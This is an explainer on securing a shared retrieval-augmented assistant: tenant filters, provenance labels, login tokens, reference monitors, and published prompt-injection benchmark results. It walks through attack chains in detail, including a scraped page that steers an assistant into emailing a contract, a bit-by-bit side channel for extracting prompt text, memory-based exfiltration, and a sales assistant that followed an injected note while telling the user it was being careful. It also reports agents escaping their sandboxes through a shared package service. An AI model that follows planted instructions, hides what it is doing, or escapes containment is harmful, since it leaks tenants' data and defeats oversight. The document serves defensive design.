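# Trust boundaries in a retrieval-augmented assistant with user uploads and scraped web pages

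## The assistant, its tenants and the people who can write to its knowledge base

A retrieval-augmented assistant answers questions by searching a store of documents and passing what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Companies use such assistants for material that no public model learned in training, such as contracts, manuals, support tickets or last week's price list. A firm that sells one often runs a single copy for many customers, because separate copies would cost more and take more work to maintain. The customers then share a search index, a model and a set of tools, but each expects its own documents to stay private. Some of the documents are files that users upload, and others are web pages collected by a scraper, a program that copies pages automatically. The text that reaches the model therefore includes the work of many people whom neither the operator nor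 the customer has dealt with. A system can correctly control who may read a passage and still be wrong about who wrote it, or the reverse.

### How retrieval works

A model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends. Further training on a customer's files is often impractical. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it requires access to the model's weights and that its cost rises with the amount of data. Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the model unchanged and supplies it with relevant text when a user asks a question.

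Most of the processing happens before a user asks a question. A parser converts each file, such as a PDF, web page or source code file, into plain text and records metadata about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the source address, page number, section title and timestamp. The indexer then cuts the text into chunks, which the system stores and fetches as units. *AstroRAG* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for astronomy, gives typical figures of at most 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chunk, with an overlap of 30 tokens. At that setting, each chunk after the first adds 270 new tokens, so a contract of 27,000 tokens, or about forty pages, becomes 100 chunks.

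Next, an embedding model, which is a neural network, converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. A common measure of how close a question q is to a chunk c is the inner product f(q)·f(c), where f is the embedding model. A vector database stores each chunk's vector, text and metadata together.

When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it the same way, the database returns the k highest-scoring chunks, and an ordinary program called the orchestrator pastes their text into the model's prompt. For example, the pipeline in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) fetches five chunks and puts them under the word "Context", with a one-line instruction above to answer from that context and the user's question below.

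Vector search handles paraphrase well. It will match a question about ending a contract early to a clause headed "Termination". It does worse with ticket numbers, product codes and surnames, where the exact string matters. Keyword search covers those, usually with BM25, which scores a chunk by the query words that appear in it. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which BM25 beat three popular vector retrievers at supplying text to language models. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the two lists. One common rule, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each chunk the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists. A chunk that comes fifth in both lists scores 2/65, or about 0.031, and ranks above one that comes first in one list and fortieth in the other, which scores about 0.026.

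A reranker can then reorder the top candidates. Vector search is fast because the chunk vectors already exist, but this also means it never compares the words of the question directly with the words of the chunk. A reranker processes the question and the candidates together, which is more precise but slower, so systems apply it only to a shortlist.

These scores don't measure whether a user is allowed to see a document. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026), a Red Hat paper on shared assistants, states the requirement formally. For a user u and a question q, a secure search should return only documents d for which relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit, where θ is a relevance cut-off and P is the access policy. Vector search, keyword search and reranking address only the first condition, so something else must enforce the second.

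In the simplest systems, the orchestrator searches once per question. In newer ones, the model decides when to search, and search is one of several tools. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these designs, describes a loop in which the model's output names a tool and its inputs, the tool runs, and the result joins the working memory on which the model's next output depends. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. The order of events matters for security because text from a search at step one is already in the prompt when the model composes an email at step two.

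### One stream of tokens

The prompt has at least three authors. The operator writes the system instructions, which specify how the model should behave. The user writes the question. The retrieved chunks come from whoever wrote the documents. Five chunks of 300 tokens each add up to 1,500 tokens, which is usually far longer than the question.

The orchestrator may hold these parts in separate fields, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, shows how a template joins the messages and inserts special markers where each speaker's turn begins or ends. These markers are a convention that a model learns in training, so two models built on the same base can use different ones.

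*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) examines how the model processes this sequence. The model uses the same function to turn every token into a vector, whoever wrote it. This step is separate from the embedding of whole chunks for search. The word "send" gets the same vector in the operator's instructions as in a stranger's PDF. Position and markers give the model some evidence of where text came from, but the usual design has no tag of origin that later computation cannot override.

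*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the ranking that developers intend the markers to convey: system instructions outrank user messages, and tool results should inform the model without commanding it. The paper's experiments suggest that models go more by how a passage sounds than by its marker. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A programmer can send a database its command and the user's input separately, and the database will then never run the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because all they do with any text is predict the next token.

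Pant and colleagues' theorem covers only decisions that come out of the shared computation inside the model, so it does not apply when an external program decides whether a tool call may run.

### The example assistant

The assistant in this example serves 50 tenants, including two companies named Alder and Birch. A tenant here is a customer organisation that shares the system with others and must not see their private data. *Cloud computing*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), defines a tenant more loosely as a group of users who share access to a set of resources, so one customer with several departments may have several tenants. In this example, each customer is exactly one tenant.

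| Part of the knowledge base | Chunks |
|---|---|
| Private chunks of each tenant | 1,000 |
| Private chunks of all 50 tenants | 50,000 |
| Scraped chunks, visible to all tenants | 10,000 |
| Whole knowledge base | 60,000 |
| Chunks that an Alder employee may read | 11,000 |
| Chunks sent to the model for one question | 5 |

A thousand chunks is only about ten contracts of the length above. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every Alder employee may read all of Alder's chunks. Real access rules are often more specific. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* gives the example of a healthcare system in which patients may see only their own records and finance staff may see only financial data.

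Other tenants own 49,000 of the 60,000 chunks. If the best matches for an Alder employee's question were spread evenly across the store, a search with no tenant condition would fill about four of the five places with other companies' text (5 × 49,000/60,000 ≈ 4.1). The actual number is probably lower, since Alder's questions tend to resemble Alder's documents. But two firms in the same trade will have very similar contracts, and the similarity score does not favour the firm that is asking.

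The remedy is a tenant filter, a condition in the search query that limits the results to chunks the user may read. For an Alder employee, it leaves 11,000 chunks, of which 10,000 are from scraped web pages. According to Microsoft's guide, a store shared by all tenants generally needs no tenant-specific filtering, because every tenant has the right to read it. This is correct for confidentiality, but it does not address the fact that most of the chunks an Alder employee can read came from the web.

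The assistant has four tools:

- It searches the knowledge base.
- It reads a ticket database, which holds the support tickets of all 50 tenants.
- It sends email, and in the design as first built the recipient can be anyone.
- It saves a note to the knowledge base, where the note becomes a chunk that later searches can return.

The note tool lets the assistant write to its own knowledge base. If a scraped page shapes an answer and the assistant saves that answer as a note, the knowledge base then holds the page's content a second time, under a different origin.

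### Identity, permission and borrowed authority

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The *Glossary* for digital identity from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the process of proving control of something bound to an account, such as a password or a security key. A Birch employee who signs in with a password and a code from a phone has authenticated. Authorization is the decision to grant access, which NIST describes as typically automatic and based on the person's attributes. If the same employee asks for Alder's supplier contract, the system should deny access even though the sign-in was genuine.

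These checks belong at trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parties with different rights. For example, an uploaded file crosses one when it moves from an employee's laptop into a store from which the model will later receive text. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls that cross a trust boundary often need authentication and authorization, and the system may have to treat data that crosses it as untrusted, validate it or block it.

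In Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, the security author Adam Shostack reports that some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust" in "trust boundary", and he now prefers plain "boundary". A line on a diagram shows only a boundary's location, but Shostack says people also use the term for the policy that should hold there and for the technical system that enforces the policy.

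A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights to do something its requester had no right to do. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records. No single check had failed, but the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using.

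The example assistant is in the same position whenever it reads the ticket database through its own account, which can open every tenant's tickets. If a Birch user asks for an Alder ticket by number, the database checks the assistant's account and returns the ticket. Arceo and Narsing list running tools on the agent's credentials, rather than on the rights of the person asking, among the common faults of shared assistants. Hardy's compiler could be repaired, because the operating system could make it choose an authority explicitly. David C doubts that a language model can be repaired in this way and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", which is a reason to limit what it can do.

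### Three attackers

**The Birch user** has a valid account and wants Alder's data. They can type any question, upload files to Birch's part of the store and trigger any of the tools. They also see the replies, so they can try a hundred wordings of a request and keep the one that works. Arceo and Narsing list the same kind of attacker first in their threat model, a malicious tenant whose queries target another tenant's documents.

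**The outsider** has no account but sends Alder a file, such as a quotation or a job application, which an Alder employee uploads in good faith. The system correctly labels the file's chunks as Alder's private data, and the tenant filter correctly lets Alder's staff retrieve them. David C gives a close example, in which a candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. This is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that a model reads while working for someone else. The outsider can't see the assistant's replies. That hardly matters if the aim is to distort an answer, but an outsider who wants to steal a document needs a way to get it out, and the email tool is an obvious one.

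**The page owner** runs a website that the scraper visits, and may never have heard of Alder. A chunk from the page can come up for users of all 50 tenants, whereas the outsider's file can come up only for Alder's. The page owner can also edit the page between visits, so checking the first copy gives little assurance about the next. However, the page owner can't target users as precisely as the outsider can, and has to guess which questions people will ask.

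Neither the outsider nor the page owner needs access to the model or the user's prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the central danger. Of the 64 papers on attacks in its collection, 42 deal mainly with content planted before the search. This count reflects what researchers chose to study and is probably a poor guide to how often each attack occurs.

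Like Arceo and Narsing's model, the example leaves out a dishonest employee of the operator and an intruder who controls the server. Arceo and Narsing also exclude side channels, which are leaks through timing or other behaviour of the system. The example includes them because the Birch user needs only an ordinary account to measure how long a search takes.

One person can hold two of these positions. A Birch employee who also owns a scraped website can place text where Alder's assistant will retrieve it, and can test the wording beforehand by asking the same assistant questions as a Birch user.

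## Drawing the trust boundaries

The Birch user, the outsider and the page owner reach the assistant by different routes, and a check on one route doesn't cover the others. A builder has to follow the data through the whole system to find every route.

AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends starting with a data flow diagram, which traces a request through to its response and records what happens at each component. The diagram should show the system as it runs, which Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* contrasts with the simplified version in design documents. For example, a design document might show a single arrow from search to model where the code also adds earlier messages and a cached result.

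The next step is to mark the points where control passes from one party to another. Some of these points lie inside the system. Crispin Cowan, quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, counts any active part as a separate party if its access rights differ from those of another part it communicates with. For example, the orchestrator can query all 60,000 chunks, but the Alder employee it serves may read only 11,000, so there is a boundary between them even after the employee has logged in.

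For each crossing, the builder then writes down what crosses, who controls it, what the system checks and what the design assumes. Assumptions are easy to leave out because they seem obvious. Microsoft's guide to design review gives the example "all authenticated users have benign intent" and tells teams to consider what happens if such an assumption is false. The Birch user, who has a valid account, makes this one false.

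### The crossings in the example

| Crossing | What crosses | Who controls it | What the system should check | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client to server | Question, login token | The user | Signature and expiry of the token | The login service links each user to the right tenant |
| Upload to parser | A file | Its author, often not the uploader | The uploader's right to add to this tenant's documents; file type and size | Nobody can change the tenant label later |
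| Web to scraper | Page text, including hidden text | The page owner | Whether the site is on the approved list | Nothing about the page's accuracy or intent |
| Store to retrieval query | Matching chunks | Uploaders, file authors and page owners | The tenant filter | The store applies the filter correctly |
| Retrieved text to model | Five chunks | The authors of those chunks | That every chunk passed the filter | The model may repeat or follow any of it |
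| Model to tool | Tool name and inputs | Anyone whose text is in the prompt | The user's rights and the tool's own rules | No other path leads to the tool |
| Tool result to model | Tickets, search results, errors | The authors of the records | The user's right to each record | The tool keeps tenants' data apart |
| Answer to browser | Text, links, images | Anyone whose text is in the prompt | Links and images, before display | The browser will load whatever the answer contains |
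| Shared caches, logs and conversation memory | Saved questions, answers and chunks | Earlier users and authors | The tenant, on every read and write | Saved data keeps its original access limits |

The example assistant, as first built, lacks several of these checks. For instance, it reads tickets through its own account and sends email to any address.

The "who controls it" column is the easiest for builders to get wrong. For a call from the model to a tool, the entry has to include the operator, the user and whoever wrote each of the five chunks, because the wording of the call depends on everything in the prompt. A builder might naturally list only the operator, who wrote the system instructions and connected the tool.

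Microsoft's article on AI risk calls the assembly of the prompt a "first-class security boundary". A builder can defend part of this boundary by admitting only chunks the user may read, but no known method guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in those chunks. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack argues that a company should commit to the boundaries it defines and publicly abandon any that turn out to be no good. On that view, the builder should state openly that the design doesn't rely on the model to separate instructions from data, and should check tool calls and the answer instead.

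Caches, logs and memory are in the table because they connect requests that otherwise look separate. Suppose the assistant caches answers by the text of the question. An Alder employee asks "What is our notice period?" and gets an answer from Alder's contract. When a Birch employee asks the same question, the cache returns Alder's answer without running the retrieval query and its tenant filter. The cache key therefore has to include the tenant. Logs also need access limits, since a log of complete prompts gradually becomes a second copy of every tenant's documents.

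Conversation memory can cause the same kind of leak. A consultant might have accounts with both Alder and Birch. If a conversation started under the Alder login continues under the Birch login, the next prompt still includes Alder's text, even though the new search returns only text Birch may read. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing conversation state separately for each tenant and checking authorization again at every turn.

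Memory can also preserve an attacker's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's saved memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the URL of an invisible image.

### Who may read a chunk, and who may have written it

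Every chunk raises two separate questions: who may read it, and who may have written it. A tenant filter deals only with reading.

The filter correctly lets a scraped page through for all 50 tenants, even though a stranger wrote it. The outsider's quotation is harder to spot because it has the same tenant label as Alder's own price list, so no filter on that label can separate the two.

The filter can even increase the share of scraped text in the prompt. If matches were spread evenly across the store, an unfiltered search returning five chunks would include about 0.8 scraped chunks on average (5 × 10,000/60,000). A filtered search would include about 4.5 (5 × 10,000/11,000), because scraped chunks would replace most of those from other tenants' documents. The real figure will often be lower, since a question about Alder's contracts should mostly retrieve Alder's contracts.

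Each chunk therefore needs two records. The reader set lists the people or groups allowed to see the chunk, and it determines whether the chunk may enter a prompt. The provenance label records who supplied the chunk, from where and when, and it helps determine what the assistant may do once the chunk is in the prompt. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that authentication establishes where data came from but does not make the data safe or correct.

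People often merge the two questions by treating "internal" as "trusted". Schneider (2026), in *RAG security*, reports a pattern from design reviews in which teams spend hours checking what users type, then approve the documents with little scrutiny because "that's all internal data". In the example, "internal" would cover the outsider's quotation, every scraped page and every note the assistant has saved.

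Schneider describes this result in a real product, Slack AI, which answered questions using messages from a company's workspace. Any member could search the workspace's public channels, including those they had not joined. In August 2024, researchers disclosed that an attacker with an account in the workspace could post instructions in a public channel. If Slack AI retrieved that message while answering someone else, the instructions could make it produce a phishing link that leaked data from that person's conversation. Slack released a patch on the day it acknowledged the problem and reported no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. The attack did not break any rule about who could read what, since every member was allowed to read the attacker's message.

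### Why the model cannot be the enforcement point

Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak any context it receives, so isolation has to be complete before the prompt is built. Under that assumption, a builder can't save work by putting all the matching chunks into the prompt and instructing the model to use only Alder's.

Hiding the model's output does not stop an attacker from extracting text from the prompt. nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, imagines a service that reads a joke and replies only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker submits a "joke" that tells the model to answer "funny" if the first letter of its hidden instructions falls between A and M, and "unfunny" otherwise. Each reply halves the possibilities, so five replies can identify one of 26 letters, and fifty would spell out a ten-letter surname. The model will sometimes answer wrongly, but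 the attacker can repeat the question. The same method would work on any text in the prompt, including another tenant's contract.

The model is just as unsuitable for deciding which actions to allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating it the way an operating system treats an ordinary program. The model may request anything, but a separate component, the reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy and permits or refuses it. The parts that must work correctly for this to be secure form the trusted computing base. In the example, they include the login service, the code that builds the tenant filter, the store's filtering and the code that guards each tool. They don't include the model, so the design has to remain secure even if the model follows the most harmful instruction in its prompt.

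A second model could act as the guard, but the paper objects that there would be no exact specification of what that model permits, and that an attacker could write text to mislead it too. The paper accepts that training and model-based filters can substantially reduce successful attacks, but argues against making them the only barrier.

The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a way around any external barrier. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in separate sandboxes with some safeguards disabled, used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. According to the paper, the restrictions failed because they covered direct connections but not requests that the package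 service made on the agents' behalf. That explains this incident, but it doesn't establish that anyone can find every such path in a large system, and the paper calls building and validating such barriers difficult. In the example, any service that handles requests from more than one tenant therefore needs a row in the boundary table.

David C passes on a design rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Taken literally, the rule would keep Alder's private documents out of any prompt containing a scraped chunk, because the model would then have only the page owner's rights. David C applies the rule more narrowly, to tools. A model that reads email from strangers should have access only to tools the operator would give those strangers.

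### Identity comes from the login token

The checks also have to run on a machine the user doesn't control. In some designs, the customer's software runs the loop that calls the model, the search and the tools. Arceo and Narsing point out that a compromised client can then skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one. If the loop runs on the server, the user still chooses the question but can't change how the search works. Running the loop on the client is faster, and they consider it reasonable where the operator trusts every tenant, but the operator can't do that here because of the Birch user.

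The server then needs a reliable way to know which tenant is asking. AWS's *Multi-tenant RAG implementation with Amazon Bedrock and Amazon OpenSearch Service for SaaS* describes one in detail:

1. When a user logs in, the login service looks up their tenant in a table.
2. It writes the tenant's identifier into a JSON Web Token, a small signed record, and sends this to the user's browser.
3. The browser sends the token with every question.
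4. The search store checks the signature with the login service's public key and matches the tenant identifier to a role that can read only that tenant's data.

A Birch user who changes "birch" to "alder" in the token invalidates the signature, and the store rejects the request.

A sentence in the prompt offers no such protection, because anyone can type "I work for Alder". A tool's inputs can have the same weakness if the search tool has a "tenant" field and the model fills it in, because any text in the prompt, including a line on a scraped page, can influence the value. The model should supply only the search words, and the server should add the tenant from the token. AWS's threat-modelling guide likewise recommends keeping authentication parameters separate from the prompt when the model performs high-risk actions.

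Microsoft's guide to shared assistants adds that every request in the chain should carry the user's identity, and that all queries to the data stores must go through a single programming interface. This puts the access rules in one place, where they are easier to test, but the interface can't correct a wrong identity. If the login service's table lists a Birch employee under Alder, the token will still have a valid signature and every later check will pass.

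### Separate stacks, a shared store or a mixture

The boundaries remain the same whether tenants share equipment or not, but the consequences of a mistake differ.

The most isolated design gives every tenant its own store, models and tools. Arceo and Narsing note that the number of running models then grows with the number of tenants. With 50 tenants, each with one model for embeddings and one for answers, the operator would run 100 copies instead of the two a shared design needs. Copying the scraped pages into every store would raise the total from the current 60,000 chunks to 550,000. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* also reports that AWS allows at most 100 customer-managed knowledge bases per account in each region and will not raise that limit. In return, each tenant's costs are easy to measure, and a busy tenant does not slow down the others.

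A shared store is cheaper, but if the code leaves the filter out of one query, that query can return any of the 49,000 chunks that belong to other tenants. With separate stores, the same omission exposes nothing, because Alder's store contains no other company's private documents. A routing error that sends one Alder request to Birch's store exposes Birch's 1,000 chunks. Separate stores give much less protection when the system gets the tenant's identity wrong. A Birch user who found a way to choose their own tenant identifier could query the other 49 stores one after another.

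Published advice conflicts on whether tenants should share a filtered index. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions* recommends filters for departments within one company, but a separate knowledge base for each customer when customers need a compliance boundary between them. *Exam Room* calls a shared index with filters the standard pattern for many tenants, and Arceo and Narsing designed their system to make sharing safe. The advice differs partly because the filter is enforced in different places. In AWS's departmental design, ordinary application code builds the filter, so an error there can expose other groups' documents. In the login-token design, the store applies its own condition, so a mistake in the application code is less dangerous, although a badly written role could still expose everything.

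The possible damage also matters. AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* describes access across tenants as an event a software provider might not recover from. An operator with a few large customers in a regulated industry has good reason to pay for separate stores, but Microsoft advises against them for large numbers of small tenants.

Mixed designs can separate some components and share others. In AWS's *The bridge model*, all tenants share the web servers, but each has its own application servers and storage. AWS's *Tier-based isolation* instead describes putting most customers in a shared environment and a premium customer in a dedicated one. The example could have 50 private stores of 1,000 chunks each, one shared store for the 10,000 scraped chunks, and one set of models. The total would still be 60,000 chunks, and a forgotten filter would expose no other tenant's files, but the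 operator would have 51 stores to maintain. The example keeps its single store, which is the cheapest of these designs to run, although a filter error would do the most harm there.

None of these choices changes who wrote the text. A dedicated stack for Alder would still contain the outsider's quotation, and its model would still receive the scraped pages.

### Missing labels and outdated diagrams

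A filter works only if every chunk has the right label. AWS's departmental guide warns that an unlabelled document could bypass the filter, and its sample code is meant to drop such files before indexing. But the code removes items from a Python list while looping over it, so the loop skips the item after each one it removes. If two unlabelled files are next to each other, the second stays in the list.

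The harm from this depends on how the filter treats a blank label. Suppose the builder leaves the tenant field blank for scraped pages, and the filter for an Alder employee accepts chunks marked "Alder" or blank. A Birch upload that loses its label then becomes visible to all 50 tenants. Marking scraped pages "public" avoids this, because the filter can then reject every chunk with a blank label.

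Diagrams also go out of date. AWS's threat-modelling guide advises reviewing the threat model when a new feature significantly changes the flow of data. The example's note tool is such a feature. Chunks used to come only from uploads and the scraper, but the tool lets the model add them too, so the diagram now needs an arrow from the model back to the store.

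## Why every retrieved passage is untrusted data

The tenant filter controls which chunks may enter the prompt, but a chunk that gets in can do harm in two ways. It can contain instructions that the model follows as though they came from the operator or the user, which is indirect prompt injection. It can also contain false statements that the model repeats to the user. Poisoning means planting documents so that the model gives false answers or answers the attacker chose. The two harms need separate treatment, because a model that ignored every instruction in a document would still repeat the document's wrong figures.

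### From a web page to a tool call

Suppose the page owner runs a site about industrial pumps and adds a paragraph telling any AI assistant to look up the reader's supplier contract and email it to a certain address. In the example assistant as first built, the attack would run as follows:

1. The scraper copies the page. The paragraph comes along even if the page owner has hidden it from human visitors.
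2. The indexer cuts the page into chunks and marks them as public. One chunk contains the paragraph and some ordinary text about pump seals.
3. An Alder employee asks which seal suits a pump, and the chunk ranks among the five best matches.
4. The orchestrator pastes the five chunks into the prompt with the employee's question.
5. The model calls the search tool with the words "supplier contract". The search returns Alder's contract, because the employee has every right to read it.
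6. The model calls the email tool with the contract's text and the page owner's address, and the tool sends the message.

The tenant filter works correctly at steps 3 and 5. The attack fails if the chunk doesn't rank in the top five, if the model ignores the paragraph, or if the email tool rejects the address. The builder fully controls only the email tool, because the page owner can improve the chance of retrieval by writing about a popular subject, and the model's response depends mostly on how its developer trained it.

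Reco, a security vendor, describes a similar failure in a test of a sales assistant running on Anthropic's Fable. The testers put a fake "internal CRM routing note" in a customer record, directing the assistant to look up a different company's deals. The model had system instructions to treat such fields as passive data and never follow instructions in them, but it ran the query anyway and told the user it was checking that they wouldn't "step on an existing deal". This shows that an injected action can look like careful work to the user, though a single vendor's test can't establish how often such injections succeed.

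### How often models follow injected instructions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, maintains a benchmark of prompt injections that people wrote for its public competitions. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports results on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan and its partners chose because they worked across several models. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as sending out private data or making a payment. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once in 2.0% of cases. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

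If 10,000 sessions read a hostile page, an attack success rate of 0.2% means about 20 successful attacks, and 3.1% means about 310. With the 50 tenants in the example, 10,000 sessions is only 200 per tenant.

However, the average hides large differences between scenarios. If 15 attempts were independent and each had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%. The reported 2.0% is lower, which suggests that the successes cluster in some scenarios. For example, if no attempts succeeded in 27 of the 28 scenarios and 5.6% succeeded in the last one, the average for a single attempt would be 0.2%. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 58% in the weak scenario, which averages to 2.1% over all 28.

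The same pattern is clearer at higher success rates. If each attempt independently had a 3.1% chance of success, 38% of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts, almost twice the 20.0% reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an older Gray Swan test in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If those attempts had been independent, the 100-attempt rate would have been 99%.

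An operator therefore can't assume that 0.2% is the rate for its own assistant. If the assistant resembles the weak scenario in the illustration, the hostile page succeeds about 560 times in 10,000 sessions, but the page may never succeed if the assistant resembles one of the others.

Gray Swan also replaces and adds attacks over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, use a larger collection. Anthropic's version has 37 scenarios.

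| Model | Attacks in the test | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 2.0% | No additional ones | Anthropic, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 20.0% | Those of the public service, if any | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | 4.8% | General blocking classifiers | Anthropic, September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | 1.0% | General blocking classifiers | Anthropic, September |
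| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,804 | 9.2% | Those of the public service, if any | Anthropic, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% | Not stated | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% | Safeguards enabled | OpenAI, September |

All three developers have since released newer models, but the table still shows how much the result depends on the test. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose by about a third. These increases seem to be mainly due to newer attacks.

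Comparisons between developers are also rough. The "general blocking classifiers" in the table check for dangerous requests, such as in hacking or biology, and can redirect a request to an older model. They did so in 23% of the Fable 5.1 test runs. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, whose safeguards it did not know. The gap between 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra is large enough to matter to a buyer, but the two models were not tested under equal conditions.

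Fable 5.1 failed mostly in scenarios where it operated a computer through its screen, with a failure rate of 4.1% within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.0% in scenarios where it called tools, which is encouraging for the example assistant because it also calls tools.

### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark of fixed attacks doesn't measure how well a model resists an attacker who keeps changing the text. Gray Swan has a separate attack program, Shade, that learns from its failed attempts. For the September system card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same 40. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 90.93% of the attempts succeeded, and Shade broke every scenario at least once. In July, single attempts from the fixed benchmark had succeeded against the same model 0.2% of the time.

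The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but only when a classifier had redirected the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is good evidence of progress, although zero successes in 2,826 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.1%. The classifier also didn't choose at random which requests to redirect, so those that reached Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks. Redirection also means that the model answering a request may not be the one whose resistance figures the builder looked up.

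Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, since real attackers rarely know the deployment they are attacking and risk detection if they try repeatedly. That is a fair objection to using 90.93% as a forecast, but it is weaker for a shared assistant, because a Birch employee who also owns a scraped page can test attacks on the same deployment that Alder uses.

OpenAI's internal results also vary widely with the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly by a user and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content. In another test, which OpenAI repeatedly revised to provoke failures, an agent on a browsing task could open a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6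 Astra both found the board in nearly every run. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

All these rates are conditional on an attack. TechRepublic points out that the probability of a breach in a working product also depends on how often criminals plant such text and what the assistant can do, so OpenAI's percentages don't measure that probability.

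### What delimiters, warnings and classifiers buy

A builder who can't retrain the model can still change its prompt. The simplest measure is to put a marker, called a delimiter, before and after the retrieved text and add a system instruction to treat everything between the markers as data. If the marker is always the same, an outsider can write the closing marker into a file and follow it with text that appears to come from the operator. Using a new random marker for each request prevents this forgery, but the model may still follow instructions inside the markers.

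The orchestrator can also add a warning after the chunks, reminding the model to complete the user's task and ignore any other requests. Google calls such reminders "security thought reinforcement" and lists them among the layers that protect Gemini. They add a few dozen tokens per question, so there is little reason to omit them.

How much written instructions help depends on the model. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which is probably noise. These tasks were not injection attacks, so the comparison is indirect. Reco did test an injection attack, and an explicit warning did not stop the model.

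Prompt-level defences look better against attackers who don't know about them. According to *SecurityBrief UK*'s summary of Google DeepMind's white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the baseline defences greatly reduced the success of simple attacks but did worse once the attacks were adapted. Anthropic's system cards cite a broader study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

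Model developers can instead train the model to resist injections. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini on examples in which the correct response was to carry out the user's original request. OpenAI rewarded an attacking model, GPT-Red, for finding successful attack prompts, and trained its other models to withstand them. An attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A builder gets these gains by using a recent model and keeping it up to date.

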